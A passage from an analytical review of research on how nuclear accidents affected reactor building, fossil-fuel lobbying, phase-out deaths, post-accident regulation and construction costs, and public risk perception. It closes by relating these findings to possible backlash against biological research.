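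Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on reactor construction outside a few countries, and that Lucens had no negative effect worldwide. Chernobyl reduced construction. The effect wore off by 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, but lasted until the end of the data in Germany, Belgium and Canada. The published version (Csereklyei 2014) kept the main findings.

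Csereklyei's regression implies that Chernobyl led countries to begin building about 56 percent less nuclear capacity than they otherwise would have, or about 42 percent less if one also allows for a steady downward trend. Csereklyei writes that countries would have begun 82 percent more capacity without the accident, but this misreads the coefficient of −0.82, because the regression uses logarithms.

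These percentages give a rough idea of how many of the 389 reactors remain when construction starts are counted instead of operating reactors. Builders began about five reactors a year worldwide between 1987 and 2009. If that rate was 42 to 56 percent lower than it would have been without Chernobyl, the accident prevented roughly 80 to 150 reactors over those 23 years. Makarin and colleagues' method gives about 235 for the same period. The lower range is still a large effect, but it accounts for far from all of the slowdown.

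Even that range could be too high or too low, because Csereklyei's method also has problems. Most countries began no reactors in most years, and logarithms exaggerate the step from none to one, so that going from none to one large reactor counts about ten times as much as going from one to two. Csereklyei also used a computer to test more than 30,000 combinations of how long each accident's effect lasted in each country, and kept the combination that fit best. This makes it easy to mistake coincidences for effects. According to the results, for example, the little-known accident at Lucens held back Chinese reactors until 2004. Csereklyei calls some of these findings "highly questionable."

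For the United States, the two studies blame different accidents. Csereklyei finds a very large effect from Three Mile Island that lasted until 2009, and nothing from Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues treat Three Mile Island as a minor event and Chernobyl as the turning point. Most of the contradiction disappears once one recalls the earlier collapse in American orders. It reached construction starts at about the time of Three Mile Island, and operating reactors some years after Chernobyl. So each study dates the same decline to whichever accident came closest to the stage of building that it measures. (Csereklyei's data also leave out nearly all the American reactors that owners abandoned half-built after Three Mile Island, so the study can't measure the harm that the accident may have done to them.)

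Csereklyei found no significant effect from interest rates or inflation, but had complete figures for only two countries, the United States and South Africa. This is weak evidence that borrowing costs didn't matter, which would be surprising for plants that cost so much to finance.

### Countries that gave up before they had a reactor

Accidents may do more to discourage newcomers than to stop countries with an established industry. *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption* (Kim, Yasmine and colleagues, 2023, in the Korean Nuclear Society's journal) studied 51 countries that had planned or begun a nuclear program since 1960 but had no working reactor by 2020. It used more than 180 news reports, papers and other documents to record when each country scrapped, suspended or postponed its plans, and when it regained interest.

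In the year of a major accident and the two years after it, the odds that a country would halt its program were about 2.3 to 3.1 times as high as in other years. A change of national leader also roughly doubled the odds. The effect was similar, and a bit more consistent, when the analysis included only new leaders whose support came from a different social or political group.

In the Philippines, the effect of Chernobyl is hard to separate from that of a change of government. Ferdinand Marcos's government had built a reactor at Bataan. Corazon Aquino replaced Marcos in February 1986, Chernobyl exploded in April, and Aquino's government decided not to run the plant. In Greece, a change of government seems to have mattered more than an earthquake. The ruling party still supported a nuclear plant after a strong earthquake near Athens in February 1981, but the Socialists won an election that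 October and dropped the project.

Kim and colleagues list 22 countries that halted their nuclear plans after Fukushima, some of them several times. Fourteen did so by the end of 2013. Kenya did so in 2020, but Fukushima was probably not the main reason.

This study has a similar weakness to the Chernobyl estimate. Accident years are the same for every country, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of an accident from the effects of other worldwide events at the time. The accident years beginning in 1979 overlap with the second oil shock, and those beginning in 1986 with the collapse in oil prices. The sample also includes only countries that had failed to get a reactor running by 2020. It leaves out the United Arab Emirates, which began building after Fukushima and succeeded, so the study may exaggerate how easily accidents deter newcomers.

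The results on democracy are mixed. Once a democracy had halted its program, its odds of staying out of nuclear power were about three to six times those of other countries. The difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time, but political systems rarely change, which makes any effect hard to detect this way. Democracy made no clear difference to whether a country halted its program.

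The earlier studies that Kim and colleagues review also disagree. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that major accidents made reactor construction less likely, and that Chernobyl affected highly authoritarian countries less than democracies. Cherp and coauthors found no consistent effect of accidents on which countries adopted nuclear power. Paul Thurner and colleagues found that democracies took no longer than autocracies to build a reactor, which is some evidence against the idea that delays in democracies explain the slowdown. However, they did not examine the years after Chernobyl separately.

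Chernobyl probably reduced reactor building, since the effect shows up in construction starts as well as in operating reactors, and newcomers also seem to have reacted to accidents. The size of the reduction is far less certain, and the figure of 389 is best treated as an upper estimate.

### How fossil-fuel interests used the accident

Makarin and colleagues also have a theory of how fear turned into policy. Nuclear power competes with coal, oil and gas, and the coal industry had campaigned against government support for nuclear power since at least the 1960s, through a lobby that included mining companies, miners' unions and railroads. Public fear might make such lobbying more effective, because politicians who vote against reactors would then please both donors and voters. It could also make lobbying unnecessary, if politicians would turn against reactors anyway.

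One study examined the campaign donations of 381 American fossil-fuel companies from 1979 to 2014. Compared with other firms, these companies gave about 40 percent more in the 1986 election cycle, when the Chernobyl accident happened, than in the one before, and about 49 percent more over the following decade. The difference faded after 2000, then jumped to about 145 percent after Fukushima. The early increase came mainly from more companies donating, since those that donated did not clearly give more.

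The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The 1986 cycle began well over a year before Chernobyl, and the fall in oil prices gave oil companies many other things to ask Congress for. After 2011, the boom in shale drilling and new climate rules did the same. These causes would affect energy and non-energy firms differently, so comparing the two groups doesn't rule them out.

Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to about 37,000 individual voting records on nuclear bills in the House and Senate. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress became more hostile to nuclear power when they received more fossil-fuel money. The change was larger on closely divided bills and on 37 bills that the researchers judged most important to nuclear investment. Because the comparison follows the same politicians over time, it can't merely reflect fossil-fuel companies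 favoring lifelong opponents of nuclear power. The companies could still have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds.

Newspapers showed a similar pattern. The researchers collected the three largest dailies in each state for the six months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to classify their articles about nuclear energy. After Chernobyl, papers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than others did. The researchers estimated that twice as much advertising was associated with at least a fifth more such articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, so if they influenced the coverage, it was because editors wanted to keep them as customers. But newspapers with many oil or coal advertisements probably also had many readers who worked in those industries, and editors might have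 been writing for those readers.

The British evidence is the cleanest because trade unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, so the economists could see who had ties to coal. Margaret Thatcher's government had defeated the miners' strike a year before Chernobyl and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners. After the accident, members sponsored by the miners' unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about one and a half a year each, relative to other members. That is a large change, because the average member gave only about one every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change. If Chernobyl had made the miners' members more worried about safety in general, one would expect them to have also talked more about hospitals, health or nuclear weapons, but they did not.

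Most of the increase in speeches came in 1987, around a general election, rather than in the weeks after the accident. This timing fits a political campaign better than sudden fear.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in fossil fuels took advantage of Chernobyl, but much weaker evidence that they kept reactors from being built, because Makarin and colleagues never estimate how many plants the lobbying prevented. Congress had no new American orders to block in 1986. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, since a central board made most of the decisions. In the 2023 version, Makarin and colleagues reported that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large. Lobbying might explain that, but so might cheap coal and gas.

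The theory suggests that the size of a backlash against biomedical research depends partly on who stands to gain from it. Coal companies and miners could sell more coal if there were fewer reactors. No industry would obviously profit in the same way from less research on viruses, although politicians and campaign groups could still find an accident useful.

### Deaths and costs from closing or not building reactors

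If accidents reduced nuclear power, other sources had to supply the electricity, and for decades this often meant burning coal. Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Several economists have therefore tried to estimate how many people died because countries closed reactors or never built them.

The largest figure again comes from Makarin and colleagues, who put the worldwide loss at 318 million years of life. They used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to compare haze in the city nearest each new nuclear plant before and after the plant opened. Leaving out China, haze fell by about a fifth. They converted this into a change in fine particles, then into life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people living in the affected areas to get about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. Multiplying that by 389 plants gives roughly 318 million years, of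 which they assign 141 million to the United States and 33 million to Britain.

The American share would come to about five months of life for every person now living in the country. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their estimate literally. Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a nuclear plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than it does now. They also say they can't judge whether the slowdown did more harm than good, because they have no reliable way to estimate the damage from the meltdowns that might otherwise have happened.

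Every problem with the estimate of 389 missing reactors also affects the total. The total appears to mix two units, because the 389 are individual reactors, while the 816,000 figure is for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. Correcting for this could cut the total by about half. Hardly any Western plants opened between 2001 and 2020, so the effect on haze comes mostly from countries with dirtier air. In the United States, a reactor built in the 1990s or later would often have replaced natural gas, which produces far fewer particles than coal.

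Estimates for Germany are more reliable because they concern working reactors that closed on known dates. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the loss of more than half the country's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants, then used it to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

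Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out costs society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to consider the phase-out worthwhile. A 2019 version of the study put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, and included the widely repeated figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year, which appears in World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Because the published cost is much lower, the older death count should no longer be quoted without a warning. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later preprint that also uses hourly data, covers the closure of all 17 reactors and likewise finds that it increased carbon emissions.

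Even in Germany, it is unclear what would have happened without the Fukushima accident. The accident revived an existing phase-out, so many of the reactors would have closed later anyway, and it is responsible only for the years of operation that Germany lost. Germany was also building wind and solar power quickly. If the decision to close reactors strengthened political support for renewable energy, a comparison that assumes the same number of wind and solar plants with or without the closures will overstate the harm.

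In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied how electricity prices, rather than pollution, affected deaths in Japan after the Fukushima accident. They describe how utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel, and prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which together hold 28 percent of the population.

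"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concludes that shutting down Japan's reactors after the Fukushima accident killed more people than the accident did. Whether this is right depends on which deaths are counted. The paper estimates that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths in 21 cities, fewer than the roughly 2,300 deaths from evacuation and displacement. But if people in the rest of Japan reacted to higher prices as those in the 21 cities did, the national total would be about 4,600. Some of the rise in prices came from expensive oil and gas on world markets, which would have affected Japan to some extent even with its reactors running, but the estimate also leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution.

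The German and Japanese studies make a fairly strong case that the response to an accident can do more harm than the radiation. This supports one part of the warning to biomedical researchers, since a backlash may harm people with no connection to the original accident. Nobody can say which Germans died because a coal plant ran longer, and it would be just as hard to identify the patients who died because a treatment came late.

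All these studies leave out a lot. The life-year estimate does not subtract the large amount of money it would have cost to build 389 reactors. Governments could have spent some of that money on filters for coal plants, which would also have saved lives. The estimate also omits nuclear waste, the risk of spreading nuclear weapons, and the benefits of slower climate change and less dependence on imported fuel.

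Building fewer new reactors may also have made existing ones more dangerous, because utilities kept old plants running longer. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of past incidents, they estimate that this aging raised the risk of an accident at each reactor. However, they did not observe more accidents, and having fewer reactors lowers the total risk.

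Of the omissions, the accidents that the slowdown prevented are the hardest to estimate. If the 389 reactors had opened at an even pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years by 2024. The world has had three severe accidents at power reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate one more would have been likely. Engineers' estimates of the risk are lower. Makarin and colleagues cite a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year for older American reactors, which would mean about a one-in-three chance of another such accident, and newer designs should be safer still.

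The direct harm from one more accident would not change the comparison much. Even Greenpeace's projection of 93,000 deaths from Chernobyl amounts to at most a few million years of life, compared with 318 million. But another accident would have frightened the public again. If Chernobyl really prevented hundreds of reactors from being built, a similar disaster in the 1990s might have prevented many more. The calculation of 318 million assumes that no such disaster would have happened.

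## Cost studies and the rules written after accidents

An accident can end reactor construction even if no one bans reactors. Critics of regulation say that after Three Mile Island, an inquiry led to new rules, the rules led to redesign and delay, and the delay added interest charges that no utility wanted to pay again. There is good evidence for each step, but costs had already been rising steeply for a decade before the accident.

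### New rules after Three Mile Island

In October 1979, a commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny put much of the blame on people and organizations. It found that training had not prepared the operators for the accident, the control room was confusing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, 18 months before the accident, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

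The NRC granted no full-power licenses in 1979, and the next year it published a long list of changes for existing and unfinished plants. Utilities had to install an indicator showing whether the relief valve was open, because the light at Three Mile Island showed only whether it had received a signal to open. They also had to put a technical adviser on every shift, improve control panels, rewrite emergency procedures and train crews on simulators.

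Another new rule required utilities to have a workable plan for evacuating people within about ten miles of a plant. This gave local governments a great deal of power, because such a plan was hard to write without their help. Suffolk County, New York, concluded in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and refused to take part in the planning. The owner finished the plant anyway, for more than $5 billion, but never ran it commercially and agreed in 1989 to sell it to the state for one dollar.

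A retrofit is a change that a regulator requires in a plant already built or under construction. It costs far more than making the same change on paper, because moving one pipe can mean moving the cables and supports around it. Delays also tend to cause more delays. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) explains that the longer a plant takes to build, the more likely regulators are to issue another rule before it is finished, which means more rework.

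### What delay does to the bill

A reactor earns nothing until it runs, so its owner has to borrow throughout construction. Suppose the owner spends a total of C evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate r. A dollar spent t years before completion grows to a debt of e^(rt) dollars by completion, so the total owed at that point is C(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT).

At 8 percent interest, a $5 billion plant costs about $6.1 billion if it takes five years to build and $7.7 billion, a quarter more, if it takes ten.

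The timing of a delay also affects its cost. If the owner spends the $5 billion in five years and then waits two years for a license, the bill comes to $7.2 billion. Spreading the work evenly over seven years would cost $6.7 billion. A dispute over a finished plant, like the one at Shoreham, therefore causes about the most expensive kind of delay.

These calculations can exaggerate the added cost when inflation is high, because the owner repays the loan in money that is worth less. With a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 3 percent, going from five years to ten adds only about 8 percent to the cost. The Energy Information Administration notes that the real rate was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

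The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, gives an example in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). A plant that took 12 years to build would cost 233 percent more than its overnight cost, which is what it would cost if it were built at once with no interest. The example assumes 7 percent inflation, 12 percent interest, and prices for nuclear labor and parts rising 2 percentage points faster than inflation. General inflation accounted for two-thirds of the increase, and finishing in eight years would have saved only about 12 percent in real terms. For more recent projects, Dunning's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* reports an estimate that delay has contributed 18 percent to costs since 2010.

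### New rules after Chernobyl and Fukushima

After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers modified the surviving reactors of the same type to make them more stable and faster to shut down. Western regulators required far fewer changes to their own plants because the Soviet design was so different. The NRC concluded in 1989 that no immediate changes to American rules were needed. Most of the new arrangements were international. Governments agreed in 1986 to warn one another promptly of accidents, and the world's nuclear operators founded an association in 1989 to inspect one another's plants. The European Union later made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria promise to close their older Soviet-designed reactors before they could join.

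If Chernobyl greatly reduced reactor building in the West, as some statistical studies suggest, it probably did so more through politics and public opinion than through the cost of new safety rules.

Fukushima led to more retrofits. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. It also required better vents on reactors similar to those at Fukushima and better water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel.

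European governments ordered stress tests of nuclear plants within weeks of the Fukushima accident. Each operator had to work out what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded what the plant was built to withstand, or if the plant lost all power or cooling. National regulators checked the answers, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work. The reviewers found that operators at four reactors would have had less than an hour to restore essential safety functions. They found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all needed improvements. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that these would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion for the 132 reactors then in the European Union. The total was large, but a small fraction of the price of new reactors.

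Japan replaced its regulator. The old agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the industry had effectively captured it. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority is more independent and can apply new standards to old reactors. It also enforces deadlines. In March 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai that had already restarted, because the company was late finishing a backup control center for use in a terrorist attack.

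Europe and Japan differed largely in timing. Most European reactors kept running while their owners made improvements, but Japan's could not restart until they met the new rules. Japan had more reason to be strict because the accident had just happened there, but its utilities had to pay for idle plants in the meantime.

### How much of the American rise came before 1979

American nuclear plants were already running far over budget before Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration studied 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars, which exclude interest and inflation. The agency counts construction from the start of site preparation. A few of the later plants were only about 90 percent complete.

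| Construction began | Plants | Estimated cost at the start | Actual cost | Estimated months | Actual months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–1967 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–1969 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–1971 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–1973 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–1975 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–1977 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

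The first group of plants took an average of seven and a half years to build, so a typical one opened around 1974. It cost twice its estimate. The second group typically opened a year or two before the accident and cost almost three times as much as expected. Utilities had noticed the trend, since their initial estimates doubled between the first group and the fifth, but the estimates still fell further behind actual costs.

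The Office of Technology Assessment compared plants by completion date. A typical plant cost $430 per kilowatt in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978, again in 1982 dollars without interest. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. By this measure, about 46 percent of the rise came before the accident. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the last figure relies on utilities' 1983 estimates, and utilities nearly always underestimated costs.

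The early rise looks larger in percentage terms. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that costs rose by about 190 percent across 48 reactors finished before the accident, then by 50 to 200 percent across 51 reactors finished after it. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributes part of the early increase to growth in the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A federal court also ruled in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that regulators must examine environmental effects more thoroughly, which affected 88 reactors.

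Regulation therefore raised costs before 1979, even though no major accident had prompted it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* also describes regulators struggling to review a growing number of different designs, while the prices of equipment, materials and labor rose rapidly.

### How much safety rules added

Pielke uses a survey by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus to argue for limits on retrofits. In the survey, reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes these differences to the rules that regulators imposed after the accident.

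But the two groups of plants differed in ways that had nothing to do with the accident. The reactors completed after it had mostly been started later, when costs were higher. Slow projects were also more likely to be unfinished in March 1979. If two utilities began identical plants in 1970 and one had problems, only the troubled plant would still have been under construction when the accident happened. So the ratio of 2.8 includes some delays and overruns from before the accident, and it overstates the effect of the new rules.

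The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the causes with a regression. With construction time and other factors held constant, overnight costs rose about 9 percent for each year later that construction began. The agency attributed this to the rules in force when construction started, whose effect was partly offset by the industry's growing experience. At that rate, costs double in eight years, which is roughly half of the proportional rise between the first and fifth groups in the table. Construction of all these plants began before the Three Mile Island accident, so those rules cannot have been a response to it.

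In the same regression, a plant that took 1 percent longer to build cost about 1.2 percent more, even excluding interest. Later retrofits are probably part of the reason, along with poor management, idle workers and low morale. The agency could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management with the data it had. It found that utilities managing their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager.

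Management clearly mattered, because costs varied so much between plants under the same federal rules. The Office of Technology Assessment listed Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina at $840 per kilowatt and Shoreham at about $3,500. Location explains part of the gap, since plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40 percent more.

The office also found evidence that rules were expensive. Steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, almost entirely because of the required checks and paperwork. The skilled labor needed per kilowatt rose about sixfold between a plant begun in 1967 and the average plant due in the early 1980s. St. Lucie 2 in Florida cost about 50 percent more than St. Lucie 1, though its owner intended the two to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management.

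*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed recent study. It begins with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled, even among plants of the same standard design. In three of the four designs examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

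They then divided the cost of one widely used type of plant into 61 categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. These costs include every kind of support work, so the figure is not the share due to regulation. The amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour also fell, five or six times faster than in the construction industry as a whole, with an abrupt drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the accident played a part, but skilled workers surveyed in that period were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of shortages of tools and materials, crowding and clashes between crews.

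Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the increase in the cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety checks that interfered with work. This building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of the cost of a plant. Most of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell. Safety was one motive for that design, so 30 percent may understate the effect of safety as a whole. The figure is not an estimate of what the rules after Three Mile Island added to the cost of a plant.

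No study reliably estimates how much of the rise in costs was caused by the rules written after accidents. The sudden fall in productivity and the difficulties at plants like Shoreham suggest that the rules had a large effect on reactors that were already partly built. But a large part of the rise, probably close to half, had already happened by 1979, and bad management accounts for some of the rest.

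### Costs in other countries

American costs could have risen because nuclear power naturally becomes more expensive as designs grow, or because of something specific to the United States. Researchers have looked at costs in other countries to try to find out which.

The 2016 survey by Lovering and her coauthors covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those built. Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, whose summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. According to Pielke, South Korea's first reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, and two begun in 1997 cost $1,690. The country had a single utility that built the same design repeatedly.

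Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the Korean figures came from the utility and that nobody had independently audited them. They added that South Korea was the only country in the survey where costs seemed to fall in the modern era. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues noted in a second reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, that the survey gave the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. In their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent had gone over budget, and the median overrun was 65 percent.

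Both replies criticize the survey for using overnight costs, which leave out interest. By the survey's own figures, interest averaged 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. This is a fair objection if the question is whether a utility should buy a reactor. Overnight costs are more useful for finding out whether reactors became harder to build. (The 46 percent probably includes inflation as well, since by the formula above it would take an interest rate of about 11 percent for ten years to reach it.)

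In an earlier study, *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) did include interest when they calculated what electricity from 99 American reactors cost as it left the plant. They argued that anyone who predicts costs far below the historical median should have to explain why. Koomey and colleagues also accept that the accident at Three Mile Island raised costs, so the two sides disagree less about it than their tone suggests.

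France is a useful comparison because it had one builder, a few standard designs and fairly stable rules. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler estimated in 2010 that French costs per kilowatt had still risen about 3.5-fold between the reactors of 1974 and those built after 1990. In 2012, the national audit office published the actual costs of all 58 reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) to calculate an average rise of 3.8 percent a year, compared with 9 percent by Grubler's estimates. Building the same type of reactor repeatedly made it cheaper, but each switch to a new type raised costs. Reactors with better safety records also tended to cost more.

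Grubler and his coauthors replied that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) adds engineering costs obtained from the French utility. French overnight costs still more than doubled, from €920 per kilowatt for a pair of reactors completed in 1980 to €2,200 for a pair completed in 2000. American costs rose about 14-fold from the cheapest reactor to the most expensive, but the most expensive, Shoreham, was not typical.

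So costs rose even in a country with stable rules, but much less than in the United States. This suggests that more complicated designs would have made American reactors more expensive even without an accident, and that the rest of the increase came more from how the United States built and regulated them.

China may be the strongest counterexample to the idea that reactors inevitably become more expensive. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled costs for individual Chinese plants. Pielke reports from their figures that the cost per kilowatt fell from about $5,180 at Daya Bay, begun in 1987 with French technology, to about $1,300 for the latest domestic design. The paper attributes the fall mainly to replacing imported parts with Chinese ones, which cost about half as much. China lowered its costs despite Chernobyl and Fukushima, but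 other countries would find it hard to match its low wages and cheap state loans.

### The operators' institute and its record

The response to Three Mile Island also had benefits, which most of the cost studies leave out. In December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta to inspect their plants and raise standards. They feared that another accident at any company's reactor could shut down everyone's. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

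INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some are permanent staff and others work at competing utilities. They spend about two weeks watching crews at work and in the simulator, interviewing employees and comparing what they see with the institute's standards. They then meet the company's managers to discuss the problems they found, and give the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at private meetings. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

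INPO cannot close a plant or fine its owner, so it relies on embarrassment, financial pressure and the regulator's power to act. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticized the management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter probably would not have worked so well if the NRC had not already closed the plant.

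American nuclear plants now run much better than they did in 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Workers' total radiation dose at an average reactor has fallen by about 90 percent since 1980. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and they have stayed around 90 percent since. The country had eight fewer reactors in 2000 than in 1990 but got about 30 percent more electricity from them, an increase equal to the output of more than 20 large new reactors.

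It is hard to say how much of these improvements was due to INPO, because every plant joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC's new rules arrived at the same time. The drop in automatic shutdowns fits the timing of INPO's work in the 1980s quite well. Most of the gain in output came later, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought up single plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that these changes raised output by about 10 percent at the reactors they affected.

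No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, and there would probably have been no meltdown even at the risk engineers assigned to older plants, about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. There have also been serious lapses. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin steel lining. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

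### Licensing reform in 2025 and 2026

Efforts to limit the cost of regulation began long before the current revival. In 1985 the NRC restricted its own power to demand retrofits. The commission must now show that a retrofit would substantially improve protection and be worth the cost, unless the change is needed for basic safety or to comply with existing rules. In 1989 the commission created a single license for building and running a reactor, so that a company would learn whether it could operate a plant before finishing it.

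The first reactors completed under a combined license, Vogtle 3 and 4, still cost about $35 billion. According to a US Department of Energy report cited by Pielke, the causes were faulty work, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and inexperienced workers. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that concrete work at Vogtle and at an abandoned twin project in South Carolina went 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. Regulation also played some part, because Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building to meet a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts.

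Congress passed another reform, the ADVANCE Act, in 2024. It lowered some of the fees that companies pay the NRC, though Pielke notes that the commission must still recover most of its costs from the industry. President Donald Trump went much further in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. He also told the commission to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, which underlies most estimates of cancer deaths from radiation.

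Reviews have already become faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied in May 2025 to build its small reactor at Clinch River, and the NRC issued the permit 16 months later. Britain is also considering changes. A government-appointed review concluded in November 2025 that the country's nuclear regulation was too complicated and too cautious, and recommended that a single body make the main decisions.

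Faster licensing should reduce interest costs and make projects less risky for investors, but it does little to speed up construction, where most of the rise in American costs occurred. Some former NRC commissioners also worry about the agency's independence, especially since Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025. Japan's regulator was too close to the industry before Fukushima, and after the accident the public had little reason to believe its assurances about the other reactors.

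## Surveys of public opinion on reactors and laboratories

The warning to biologists depends on people reacting to some accidents far more strongly than the number of deaths would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation in *Perception of risk* (1987), published in the journal *Science* a year after Chernobyl. It drew on studies in which Slovic and colleagues had asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while professional risk assessors ranked it 20th.

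The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups' rankings didn't. Students and League members thought nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they worried about what could happen in a bad year and cared about factors other than deaths.

Slovic's team asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, and two broad ones accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, which people felt most about hazards that they couldn't control or that could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that a hazard was new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

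In ratings of 81 hazards from around 1980, reactor accidents scored very high on dread and fairly high on unfamiliarity. "DNA technology," the closest item to modern biological research, was among the least familiar hazards but much closer to the middle on dread. People most wanted the government to strictly regulate the hazards they dreaded most, and unfamiliarity made less difference. By these ratings, the public was less likely to demand strict regulation of biological research than of nuclear power. But a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory could easily have changed those views since then.

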